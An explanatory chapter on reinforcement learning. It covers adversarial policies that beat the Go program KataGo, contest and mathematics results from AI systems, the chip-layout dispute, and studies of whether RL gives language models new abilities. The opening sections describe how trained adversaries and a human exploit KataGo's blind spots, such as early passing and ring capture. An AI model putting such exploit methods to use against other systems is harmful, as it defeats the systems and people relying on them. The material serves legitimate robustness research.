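The strongest open-source Go program, KataGo, learns by the same kind of self-play as AlphaZero. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who started each game with two extra stones on the board, worth about 18 points. Shin lost the first game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reported that he won the second by 4.5 points, with KataGo limited to 20 seconds a move. He won the third by 11.5 points.

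Before the match, some analysts thought a human might need a six-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Park Jung-sang, a professional player who commented on the match, credited the result to ten years of people training with AI. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two stones. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin's reason for choosing the handicap: "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

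People had already beaten such programs in even games, but not by playing better Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning a move, it could query KataGo's network to find out how KataGo would respond in any position.

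The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under strict computer scoring rules. After the researchers blocked this trick, a new adversary won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until a move or so before it lost the ring.

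This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour. The adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo.

A person can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and copied its method by hand. According to *Human games*, the team's collection of game records, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, whereas Shin, playing ordinary Go, needed two extra stones himself.

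One online essay is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. This is right if "superhuman" means that no person can find a way to win, and wrong if it means beating strong players who play normally. Both meanings matter in practice, since a program that is better on average can still fail badly against someone looking for its weak spots.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on positions from the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

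Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, including the one KataGo was already using. They trained a new adversary against KataGo's December 2023 version, and it won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It used a different tactic, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. A newly trained cyclic adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, the newest they tested, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

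They next tried an arms race, in which they trained an adversary, trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But the last adversary, which had trained against the final KataGo, won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096, so the defence did help when KataGo searched more.

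The remaining defence was to use a different type of neural network. KataGo and similar programs used networks that gradually combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games to a cyclic adversary.

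Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that plays only against itself always has an equally strong opponent, which makes learning possible at every level, but that opponent shares its blind spots. The program may therefore never face the positions that would expose its mistakes. If neither copy knows how to attack a ring, for example, neither will lose a game because it built one.

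One possible remedy is to train against more varied opponents, as AlphaStar did. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of this in the fighting game Street Fighter. League training and similar methods produced players that were mostly harder to exploit than one trained only in the single-player game. But every player, once frozen, eventually lost more than half its games to a new opponent trained against it.

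## Programming contests, algorithms and chip layouts

A Go program can learn without human examples because the rules determine who won. Some technical work can be scored just as exactly. A computer can time a sorting routine, run a contest program on hidden test cases or check a proof line by line, and repeat this for a million attempts. These tasks have no opponent, so self-play cannot keep the difficulty matched to the learner's skill. AI systems have nevertheless beaten the best human results in several of these fields. It is harder to say how much of that success comes from RL, because the strongest systems also depend on pretraining and extensive test-time search.

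### The 2025 AtCoder final

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites the previous year's top performers to Tokyo for its World Tour Finals. Programs in the algorithm division are either right or wrong, while contestants in the heuristic division work on one optimisation problem whose best answer nobody can compute, and the highest-scoring program wins. One past AtCoder problem asked for the shortest route through 50 deliveries chosen from 1,000, which allows about 10^200 combinations. The goal is exact, so the task is not open-ended, but a better answer is nearly always possible.

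In 2025 OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder World Tour Finals and entered a system in the heuristic division. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), contestants had ten hours and could resubmit without penalty, but had to wait five minutes between submissions. The ranking shown during the contest was provisional. Afterwards AtCoder tested each contestant's last submission on new inputs, so nobody could win by tuning a program to the earlier ones. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), everyone worked on identical hardware.

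Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, won the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals with about 1.81 trillion points. OpenAI's system came second with about 1.65 trillion, which put Psyho about 9.5% ahead (Government Technology, *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?*, 2025). The system ran on its own for the full ten hours. It led early, lost the lead, caught up and then fell behind Psyho near the end. OpenAI had not revealed which model it used, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, but heise online described it as comparable to o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had already released.

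Observers at the time thought that people still had better ideas and that machines made up for it with more attempts. *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, a paper from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, reports that a person might revise a program a dozen times at most in a four-hour contest, while an AI system could make about 100 revisions. Sakana's own system, ALE-Agent, also generated hundreds or thousands of candidate programs. Sakana entered it in ordinary AtCoder contests, and it came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. It struggled in two-week contests and on problems where a contestant has to design a new algorithm based on how a program behaves.

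### Sakana's win

ALE-Agent came first in a contest against 804 people in December 2025. The problem involved machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. Contestants had to decide which machines to upgrade, and in what order, to produce the most apples.

Sakana AI reported that ALE-Agent made its first submission two hours into the four-hour contest and immediately took first place. Its program built a rough plan and then improved it by simulated annealing, a standard method that makes random changes to a solution, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. The problem's author had expected this approach. But the program also removed and rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, and it gave credit to machines that were not yet running.

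Yoichi Iwata, who designs AtCoder problems and oversees its heuristic contests, said the solution went beyond what the problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had expected. Nochide had thought the problem would be hard for language models because it called for insight from experiments. He found no such insight in the system's logs, and he thought people were still better at the part of the problem that needed it. The system had won by trying a very large number of things.

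ALE-Agent won a contest by adding test-time search to existing models, without training them further. It made 2,654 calls to an OpenAI model and 2,119 to a Google one, at a total cost of about $1,300. It wrote many programs in parallel, summarised what had worked and used the summaries to write the next batch. RL may still have contributed a lot to the two underlying models. ALE-Agent's rating across all its contests corresponded to 66th place among active users, so the one win overstates how good the system was.

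### The 2026 AtCoder finals

OpenAI entered both divisions in 2026. AtCoder had invited 12 people to each, based on their 2025 results. It offered anyone who finished first and beat the AI system a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen, on top of the million-yen first prize.

The heuristic final ran over two days, with no submissions overnight. According to the South Korean data journalist 안 (Ahn) in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, contestants placed mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 different levels of brightness, one after another. They were allowed a total of 200 component changes, so they had to find a structure that could produce many levels with few changes. A human contestant briefly took the lead on the second day. OpenAI's system finished near the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the best human score.

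Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reported that the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. A score ratio is a poor measure of skill, because a small improvement in the idea can multiply the score on one problem and barely change it on another. Psyho gave a more useful measure when he guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

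The algorithm final lasted seven hours and had five problems.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved | One solved it before the system did |
| B | 900 | Solved | Solved by at least one |
| C | 1,500 | Solved | None solved it |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved by at least one |
| E | 2,500 | Solved after nearly six hours and five wrong attempts | None solved it |

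OpenAI's system scored all 8,300 points in the AtCoder contest, and the runner-up, a Belarusian who competes as tourist, scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) cites Psyho's observation that AI systems used to find an answer quickly or not at all, whereas this one worked on problem D for hours and solved it.

Little is public about how the system worked. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that it was a model plus a small amount of software for using more computing power at test time. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week, and had no internet access. Minaiev said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement since then came from pretraining, RL or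 the computing power spent during the contest.

The same uncertainty applies to the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a team event for universities. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) reported that the models could run the code they wrote but had no internet access. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission.

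### How much RL added in one contest system

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA built a system for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. They tested a fairly small model on the 2025 problems after each stage of development.

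| Stage | Score out of 600 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 130 | |
| After imitating 1.2 million worked solutions | 280 | +150 |
| After RL | 291 | +11 |
| With test-time search | 468 | +177 |

The gold-medal threshold was 438.3. More than half of the gain came from the search, which ran in five rounds. In each round the model wrote up to 200 programs, and the software submitted ten that differed from one another. The contest returned a score for each part of the problem, and the model used those scores to write the next batch. Human contestants get the same feedback and 50-submission limit, but they cannot write 1,000 programs.

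RL's share looks tiny, and Ficek and colleagues suggest some reasons. The reward was all or nothing, so a problem was useful for training only if some of its 16 attempts succeeded and others failed. An attempt could run to 255,000 tokens, with a single reward for all of them. Training was also short, at 39 steps on 2,847 problems. Without the imitation stage, RL raised the starting model's score from 130 to only about 149.

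But the worked solutions that the model imitated came from another AI system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, not from people. A team can therefore benefit from someone else's RL by training on demonstrations from the resulting model, and in a table like this one the gain appears under imitation. On the IOI problems, the imitating model earned 48.5% of the points in a single attempt, against 55.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on another set of contest problems.

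RL's contribution to the team's main result is also hard to measure. For the 2026 olympiad, the team used a much larger model with no contest-specific RL, because it lacked the resources for RL at that size. But the team had started from a version of the model that had already been through RL, and the model's demonstrations came from GLM-5.2, whose predecessor, GLM-5, had also been through RL. The system took the problems live, under the students' time limits and without internet access, and scored 535.4, while the best student scored 498.27. The run used up to 760 graphics processors. The entry was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it.

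The researchers compressed the model so that it ran 3.7 times faster, although this cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. They trusted search enough to accept weaker individual attempts in exchange for more of them.

### Sorting routines found without human examples

Search played a different role in AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that learned to write very short programs from scratch. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it to look for faster routines for sorting three, four or five items. Programs that sort long lists call these routines repeatedly, so saving a single instruction matters.

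AlphaDev treats writing a sorting program as a one-player game, which it plays with an extended version of AlphaZero's learning and tree search. Each move adds one low-level processor instruction to the program. After each move, the computer runs the program so far on test inputs and gives a reward for correct output and speed. For three items, the tests can cover every possible order. The game is hard because one wrong instruction can ruin the whole program.

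AlphaDev's program for sorting three items had 17 instructions, against 18 in the best human version. For five items it had 42 against 46, and for four it matched the human version at 28. Part of the saving came from removing a step that people had not noticed was redundant. The usual routine computes the smallest of three numbers A, B and C after an earlier step has ensured that B is no larger than C, so the program only needs to find the smaller of A and B.

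AlphaDev also wrote routines for sorting lists of varying length, where shorter programs were not necessarily faster. Its version for up to five items had 63 instructions, compared with 115 in the human version, but when the researchers trained it for measured speed, the best program ran only about 6% faster than the human one. The gain was larger for decoding numbers stored in a compact format, which AlphaDev's program did in about a third of the time. LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, adopted the fixed-length sorting routines in its standard C++ library.

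RL deserves more credit here than in any of the contest results. AlphaDev did not learn from human programs, and the tree search that found the routines also trained the network. But the programs were only a few dozen instructions long, there were few possible moves, and checking a program took almost no time. Longer programs in an ordinary programming language offer far too many moves for learning from scratch, so later systems start from a language model that already writes code.

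### AlphaEvolve and its frozen model

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves programs through a process like natural selection. A person supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, the system then picks earlier programs from a database and prompts a language model with them to get a modified version. The system compiles and scores that version, and returns only the best correct programs to the database. To keep the programs varied, it can evolve groups of them separately or keep good programs of different lengths and complexity.

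Google has put AlphaEvolve's results to use. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists scheduling jobs across data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication and designing circuits. AlphaEvolve has also improved records in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a creative generator combined with an automatic evaluator.

AlphaEvolve is test-time search, not RL, although both depend on an exact score. Good results go into the next prompt, but the language model's weights do not change. The people who write the evaluator also deserve some of the credit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which followed experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematics, found that they spent many months working out what to ask for. They discovered hidden constraints only when early results violated them, and then changed the scoring to steer the system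 towards valid solutions.

Other teams have come close to AlphaEvolve's published results with different models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system built on the same idea, matched or beat those results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Training on the one problem that matters

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) let the model learn while it searches. Their method, TTT-Discover, starts with an openly available language model from OpenAI and trains it with RL on a single problem. It makes 512 attempts, updates the weights and repeats this 50 times, for about $500. The researchers then keep the best solution and no longer need the trained model.

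Since only the best attempt counts, ordinary RL has the wrong objective. Suppose the record for a problem is 0.95. One policy always scores 0.90. Another scores 0.50 nine times out of ten and 1.00 the tenth time. Ordinary RL prefers the safe policy, whose average is 0.90 against 0.55, although it will never break the record, and the risky one will almost certainly do so within a hundred attempts. TTT-Discover instead maximises

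$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. At $\beta=30$ the safe policy gets 27.0 and the risky one 27.7, so training favours the risk. The method adjusts $\beta$ as it goes, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one makes late improvements too small to notice. It also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, using a rule much like the one in AlphaGo Zero's search but with the best result from each starting point in place of the average.

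Yuksekgonul and colleagues also took 25,600 attempts from the untrained model, which is the same number that TTT-Discover makes, and kept the best.

| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
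| Matrix routine on an H100 processor (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

The first row gives little support for crediting evolution or training, because a newer model beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 on the overlap problem with a large number of plain attempts. On the matrix routine, by contrast, the untrained model's best attempt was about four times slower than the best human entry, while TTT-Discover's beat that entry. Both had the same number of attempts, so the difference comes from training combined with the reuse of earlier solutions. The starting model also matters, since TTT-Discover with a much smaller model got 0.380932 on the overlap problem, just short of the human record.

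TTT-Discover also narrowly beat the best human score on a past AtCoder heuristic problem, by 567,062 to 566,997. It did not beat the top human entries in a second contest for processor code, and it did worse than AlphaEvolve on another inequality. The contest organisers who reviewed the matrix routine liked its strategy but noted that it stored numbers at lower precision, which the contest allowed but which might cause errors in a full-sized program.

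### Proofs and the Fourier transform

A proof covers every possible input, whereas a test suite covers only the inputs someone put in it. In a formal language such as Lean, a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. This makes proof the most reliable reward available, because a policy cannot earn it with an argument that only looks convincing. However, the checker cannot ensure that the formal statement means what people intended.

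AlphaProof, whose training was Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience, shows what this reward can achieve. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that people first translated the 2024 contest problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then solved three of the six and a second system solved the geometry problem, for a combined 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the AI systems took up to three days on some problems. During that time AlphaProof kept training by proving variations of the contest problems that it had generated itself. It therefore used RL both to prepare for the contest and, like TTT-Discover, as part of its search for solutions.

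By late 2026, general-purpose models were proving many new theorems. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reported that OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-created solutions at once that October. One result that month concerned the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies and is among the most used calculations in computing. Since the 1960s, the standard method has taken a number of steps proportional to n log n for a signal of n points. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) discusses an AI-generated algorithm from OpenAI that needs very slightly fewer steps.

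In November OpenAI settled the question for the standard model theorists use to count such steps, with a proof checked in Lean. About n times the square root of log n operations are enough, and no method can use fewer. For a million points, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. These figures leave out constant factors, which determine whether an algorithm is faster on a real machine.

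Timing programs could not have established this, because the claim covers signals of every length and methods nobody has written. The result also clearly goes beyond any human example. But it provides little evidence about RL in particular, because OpenAI's models combine pretraining on human mathematics with RL and heavy use of computing power, and a finished proof does not show which of these produced the idea.

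### The dispute over chip layouts

Chip layout is closer to what people usually call design. Engineers place large blocks called macros, mostly memory, and then fit millions of small logic cells around them. They try to keep the wires short and avoid crowding too many into one area. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a policy to place the macros one at a time, and another algorithm then placed the cells. The reward was based on estimates of wire length, crowding and density, because a full evaluation takes hours.

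The policy trained on blocks from earlier Google chips before it was applied to a new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of Google's engineers in power use, speed and area. They also compared it with RePlAce, an academic placement program. Google used the method in its next AI chip.

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the unreleased parts of Google's method and compared it with stronger baselines. Simulated annealing, the decades-old technique that ALE-Agent favoured, generally did better than Google's method, as did human experts and a commercial tool. They also found that Google's software took starting positions from another company's commercial program, and that its results got worse without them. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued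 in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the original baselines were too weak and that outsiders could not reproduce the results.

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the practice on earlier blocks, used a twentieth as many machines to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early and tested on outdated kinds of chip. They added that Google had used the method in several generations of its chips, and that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

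The complaint about skipped practice is serious, because learning from earlier chips was the main advantage that Google claimed over methods that start afresh each time. But Google had not published a trained model when Cheng and colleagues ran their tests, and Google's own chip blocks are secret, so they could not have repeated the original experiment. Use in real chips shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture. To show that RL makes better layouts than simulated annealing, a test would have to give both methods the same blocks, hardware and time.

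## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

OpenAI's contest and mathematics results come from systems that combine pretraining, RL and heavy search, so they can't show what RL adds on its own. Researchers get closer to isolating its effect by testing smaller models before and after RL. They agree that RL makes a model answer correctly more often, but disagree about why. Some think RL only makes the base model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Others think RL can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

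### Giving the base model more attempts

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and RL raises that to 90%. This is a large gain on a single attempt, but the base model could already solve the problem. Given 64 attempts, it has about a 96% chance of getting at least one correct answer.

Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

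$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At a large k, such as 256, pass@k is closer to coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all.

RL can raise a model's average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time. If RL raised its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowered it to one in 10,000 on the second, its pass@1 would rise from 5% to 45%, while its pass@64 would fall from 96% to about 50%.

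In practice, researchers make $n$ attempts at each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how many of the possible groups of k attempts would include a success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct attempts out of 128, for example, pass@64 is 94%.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of ability as a problem that the RL-trained agent can solve and the base model cannot, however many attempts it gets. Taken literally, this definition is almost impossible to satisfy, because a model that samples from all its possible tokens gives every text some tiny probability and would eventually write any solution. Claims about what a model "can" solve therefore assume a limit, usually between 64 and 1,024 attempts.

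### Why rare successes go unrewarded

RL needs at least one successful attempt to reinforce, and the same formula gives the chance of getting one. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 96%. If it succeeds on one in 10,000, the chance is about 0.6%.

According to *Knapsack RL* (2025), a problem with a 1% success rate takes 100 attempts on average to produce a learning signal, and 229 attempts for a 90% chance of one. If the success rate is one in 10,000, it takes 10,000 attempts on average and about 23,000 for a 90% chance. Training runs often make only 8 or 16 attempts per problem. Making more attempts helps with moderately hard problems, but *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes that very rare solutions are still unlikely to appear.

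*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes how this limits gains in pass@256. In a group of eight attempts, the lowest nonzero success rate that training can observe is one in eight. A model that succeeded that often would solve the problem within 256 attempts almost every time, so further training on it can barely raise pass@256. The problems that could raise it are mostly those on which all eight attempts fail, and the model learns nothing from those. Some problems that usually fail all eight attempts already have a high pass@256, however. At a 1% success rate, the model has a 92% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts and also a 92% chance of failing all eight.

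Some problems look impossible only because of the training settings. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that letting a 120-billion-parameter model write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt instead of 16,000 cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. Other problems remain unsolved even after long training. In *POPE* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained for a long time on problems it mostly could not solve earned any reward on only about 6% of them, and encouraging it to vary its choice of tokens did not help.

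### The study that started the dispute

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared how well models handled mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after RL. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained versions did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

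In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and kept another 821 for testing.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
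| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL more than quadrupled the model's accuracy on the training problems, but with 256 attempts at each, the trained model solved slightly fewer of them than the original model. After step 150, accuracy kept rising on the training problems but barely changed on the test problems. The later steps may therefore have taught the model how to solve the training problems more than they improved its general skill.

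Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On one batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained version solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Lucky guesses can distort this kind of test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model rarely solved 25 of the school-level word problems, but at least one attempt at 24 of them used correct reasoning. Correct programs are harder to guess because they have to pass every test.

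Training a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning did raise coverage. The trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts. The stronger model's examples contained approaches that the smaller model rarely or never tried on its own.

Yue and colleagues think RL on language models has to start from a pretrained model, because a model that began with random tokens would write gibberish and never earn a reward. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, could begin with random moves because every legal game ends with a winner and a reward. Pretraining makes success possible for a language model, but it also keeps nearly all the model's attempts close to what it would have written without RL. The researchers limited their conclusion to current methods, and suggested that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might change it. Their paper was a runner-up for the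 best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

### How little RL changes

A later study, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), examined which tokens RL changes. It compared four pairs of base and RL-trained models on 500 competition problems. Within each pair, the models' top-ranked tokens differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions in the base model's answers. Where they differed, the RL-trained model's top token was usually ranked second or third by the base model. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions. Most differences occurred where the base model's next-token prediction was uncertain.

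The researchers then let the base model write, replacing its token with the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This matched the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models always chose their most likely token, so replacing every disagreement almost guarantees the RL-trained model's answer. Better evidence for sharpening is that the researchers matched or beat RL without using it. They trained base models on a few hundred of the models' own attempts at tens of problems, adjusting only the points of high uncertainty.

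Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a more informative version of the replacement test. RL had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They built a hybrid that sampled from the base model except where the base and RL-trained models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. There it used the RL-trained model's token, and it scored 18.4% overall.

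The RL-trained model began its answers with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised its score to 13.2%. The RL-trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule lowered its score to 4.5%. On 19 problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts and the hybrid solved, opening and pause words made up only about 2% of the replacements in the hybrid's correct answers, while about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Even a few changed tokens can have large effects, since the model continues from each one. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice as long as the base model's.

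With 256 attempts, the base model and the RL-trained model both reached about 61%, and the hybrid reached 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the RL-trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The RL-trained model's choices were evidently useful, but its answers were less varied than the base model's. Zhang and colleagues caution that they have not shown that this loss of variety explains the difference in coverage.

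Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, collected 29 school-level word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct, so the problems were not far beyond its ability. They had counted as newly solved because the first test used only the model's most likely answer. The result is weak evidence about problems that a base model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

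In a related model, Du and colleagues found that much of the early gain came from formatting, as RL taught the model to put its answer where the grading program would look for it. Strengthening the internal features that RL had amplified raised the base model's score from 5.0% to 19.2% under strict grading, but changed it much less when the grading ignored format.

### Sharpening without a reward

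If RL only sharpens the base model, sharpening it directly should work just as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without training. They raised the probability of each whole answer to a power, usually 4, and sampled from the resulting distribution. Low-temperature sampling does this one token at a time, which can give a very different answer.

Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to two answers with 30% each. Token-by-token sharpening compares the two openings, at 40% and 60%, and picks the first 16% of the time. Sharpening whole answers compares the three answers, at 40%, 30% and 30%, and picks the first 61% of the time. Sharpening whole answers needs a lot of computation, because a program has to rewrite parts of the answer repeatedly and compare the versions. It nearly matched RL on the 500 competition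 problems, and did better than RL on some tasks outside mathematics.

When Zhang and colleagues tried this method on three models, it recovered between 18% and 27% of RL's gain on the same 500 problems and gave no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used RL itself to sharpen models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and compared this with RL that rewarded correct answers. Sharpening gave limited gains, and rewarding correct answers gave larger and more stable ones.

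So RL does more than make a model's most probable answers more probable. The reward adds information about which plausible answers are right that is often missing from the base model's probabilities.

### Longer training and harder problems

Mingjie Liu and colleagues responded to Yue and colleagues in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that prolonged RL does expand what a model can solve. Yao, Yu and colleagues, in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), think each side is right about a different stage of training. They showed that in a simplified model, the average update to each option is its current probability multiplied by the gap between its success rate and the overall success rate.

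Suppose a model can start a type of problem in three ways.

| Opening | Success rate | Early probability | Early update | Later probability | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0% | 59% | −0.124 | 0% | 0 |
| Decent | 50% | 40% | +0.116 | 98% | −0.010 |
| Excellent | 100% | 1% | +0.008 | 2% | +0.010 |

Early training mostly replaces the bad opening with the decent one and barely changes how often the model uses the excellent one. If training stops there, the model is more accurate but may have lost some of its variety. Once the model uses the decent opening most of the time, the average score is close to that opening's score, and only the excellent opening beats it. Further training then shifts probability from the decent opening to the excellent one. This only works if the excellent opening appears during training. With a 2% chance per attempt, it appears in about 15% of groups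 of eight attempts, but with a one-in-a-million chance, it would almost never appear, however long the training lasted.

Du and colleagues saw something similar. After their model's progress seemed to have levelled off, they trained it for another 2,000 steps, and the share of answers that were correct, whatever their format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

The strongest evidence that RL gives models new abilities comes from tasks on which the base model had no success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, models with 4 and 14 billion parameters were trained on programming tasks of this kind, using partial credit to get training started. They made little progress for a long time and then improved abruptly. The same pattern appeared in a different kind of programming task, simulating bouncing balls. The researchers conclude that RL can discover new procedures, although continued training eventually made one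 model's performance collapse.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with a new RL method solved three of the 2025 AIME problems that neither the base model nor an ordinary RL-trained version had solved. The base model assigned low probability to the new model's correct solutions. Three problems are too few to show how often this happens.

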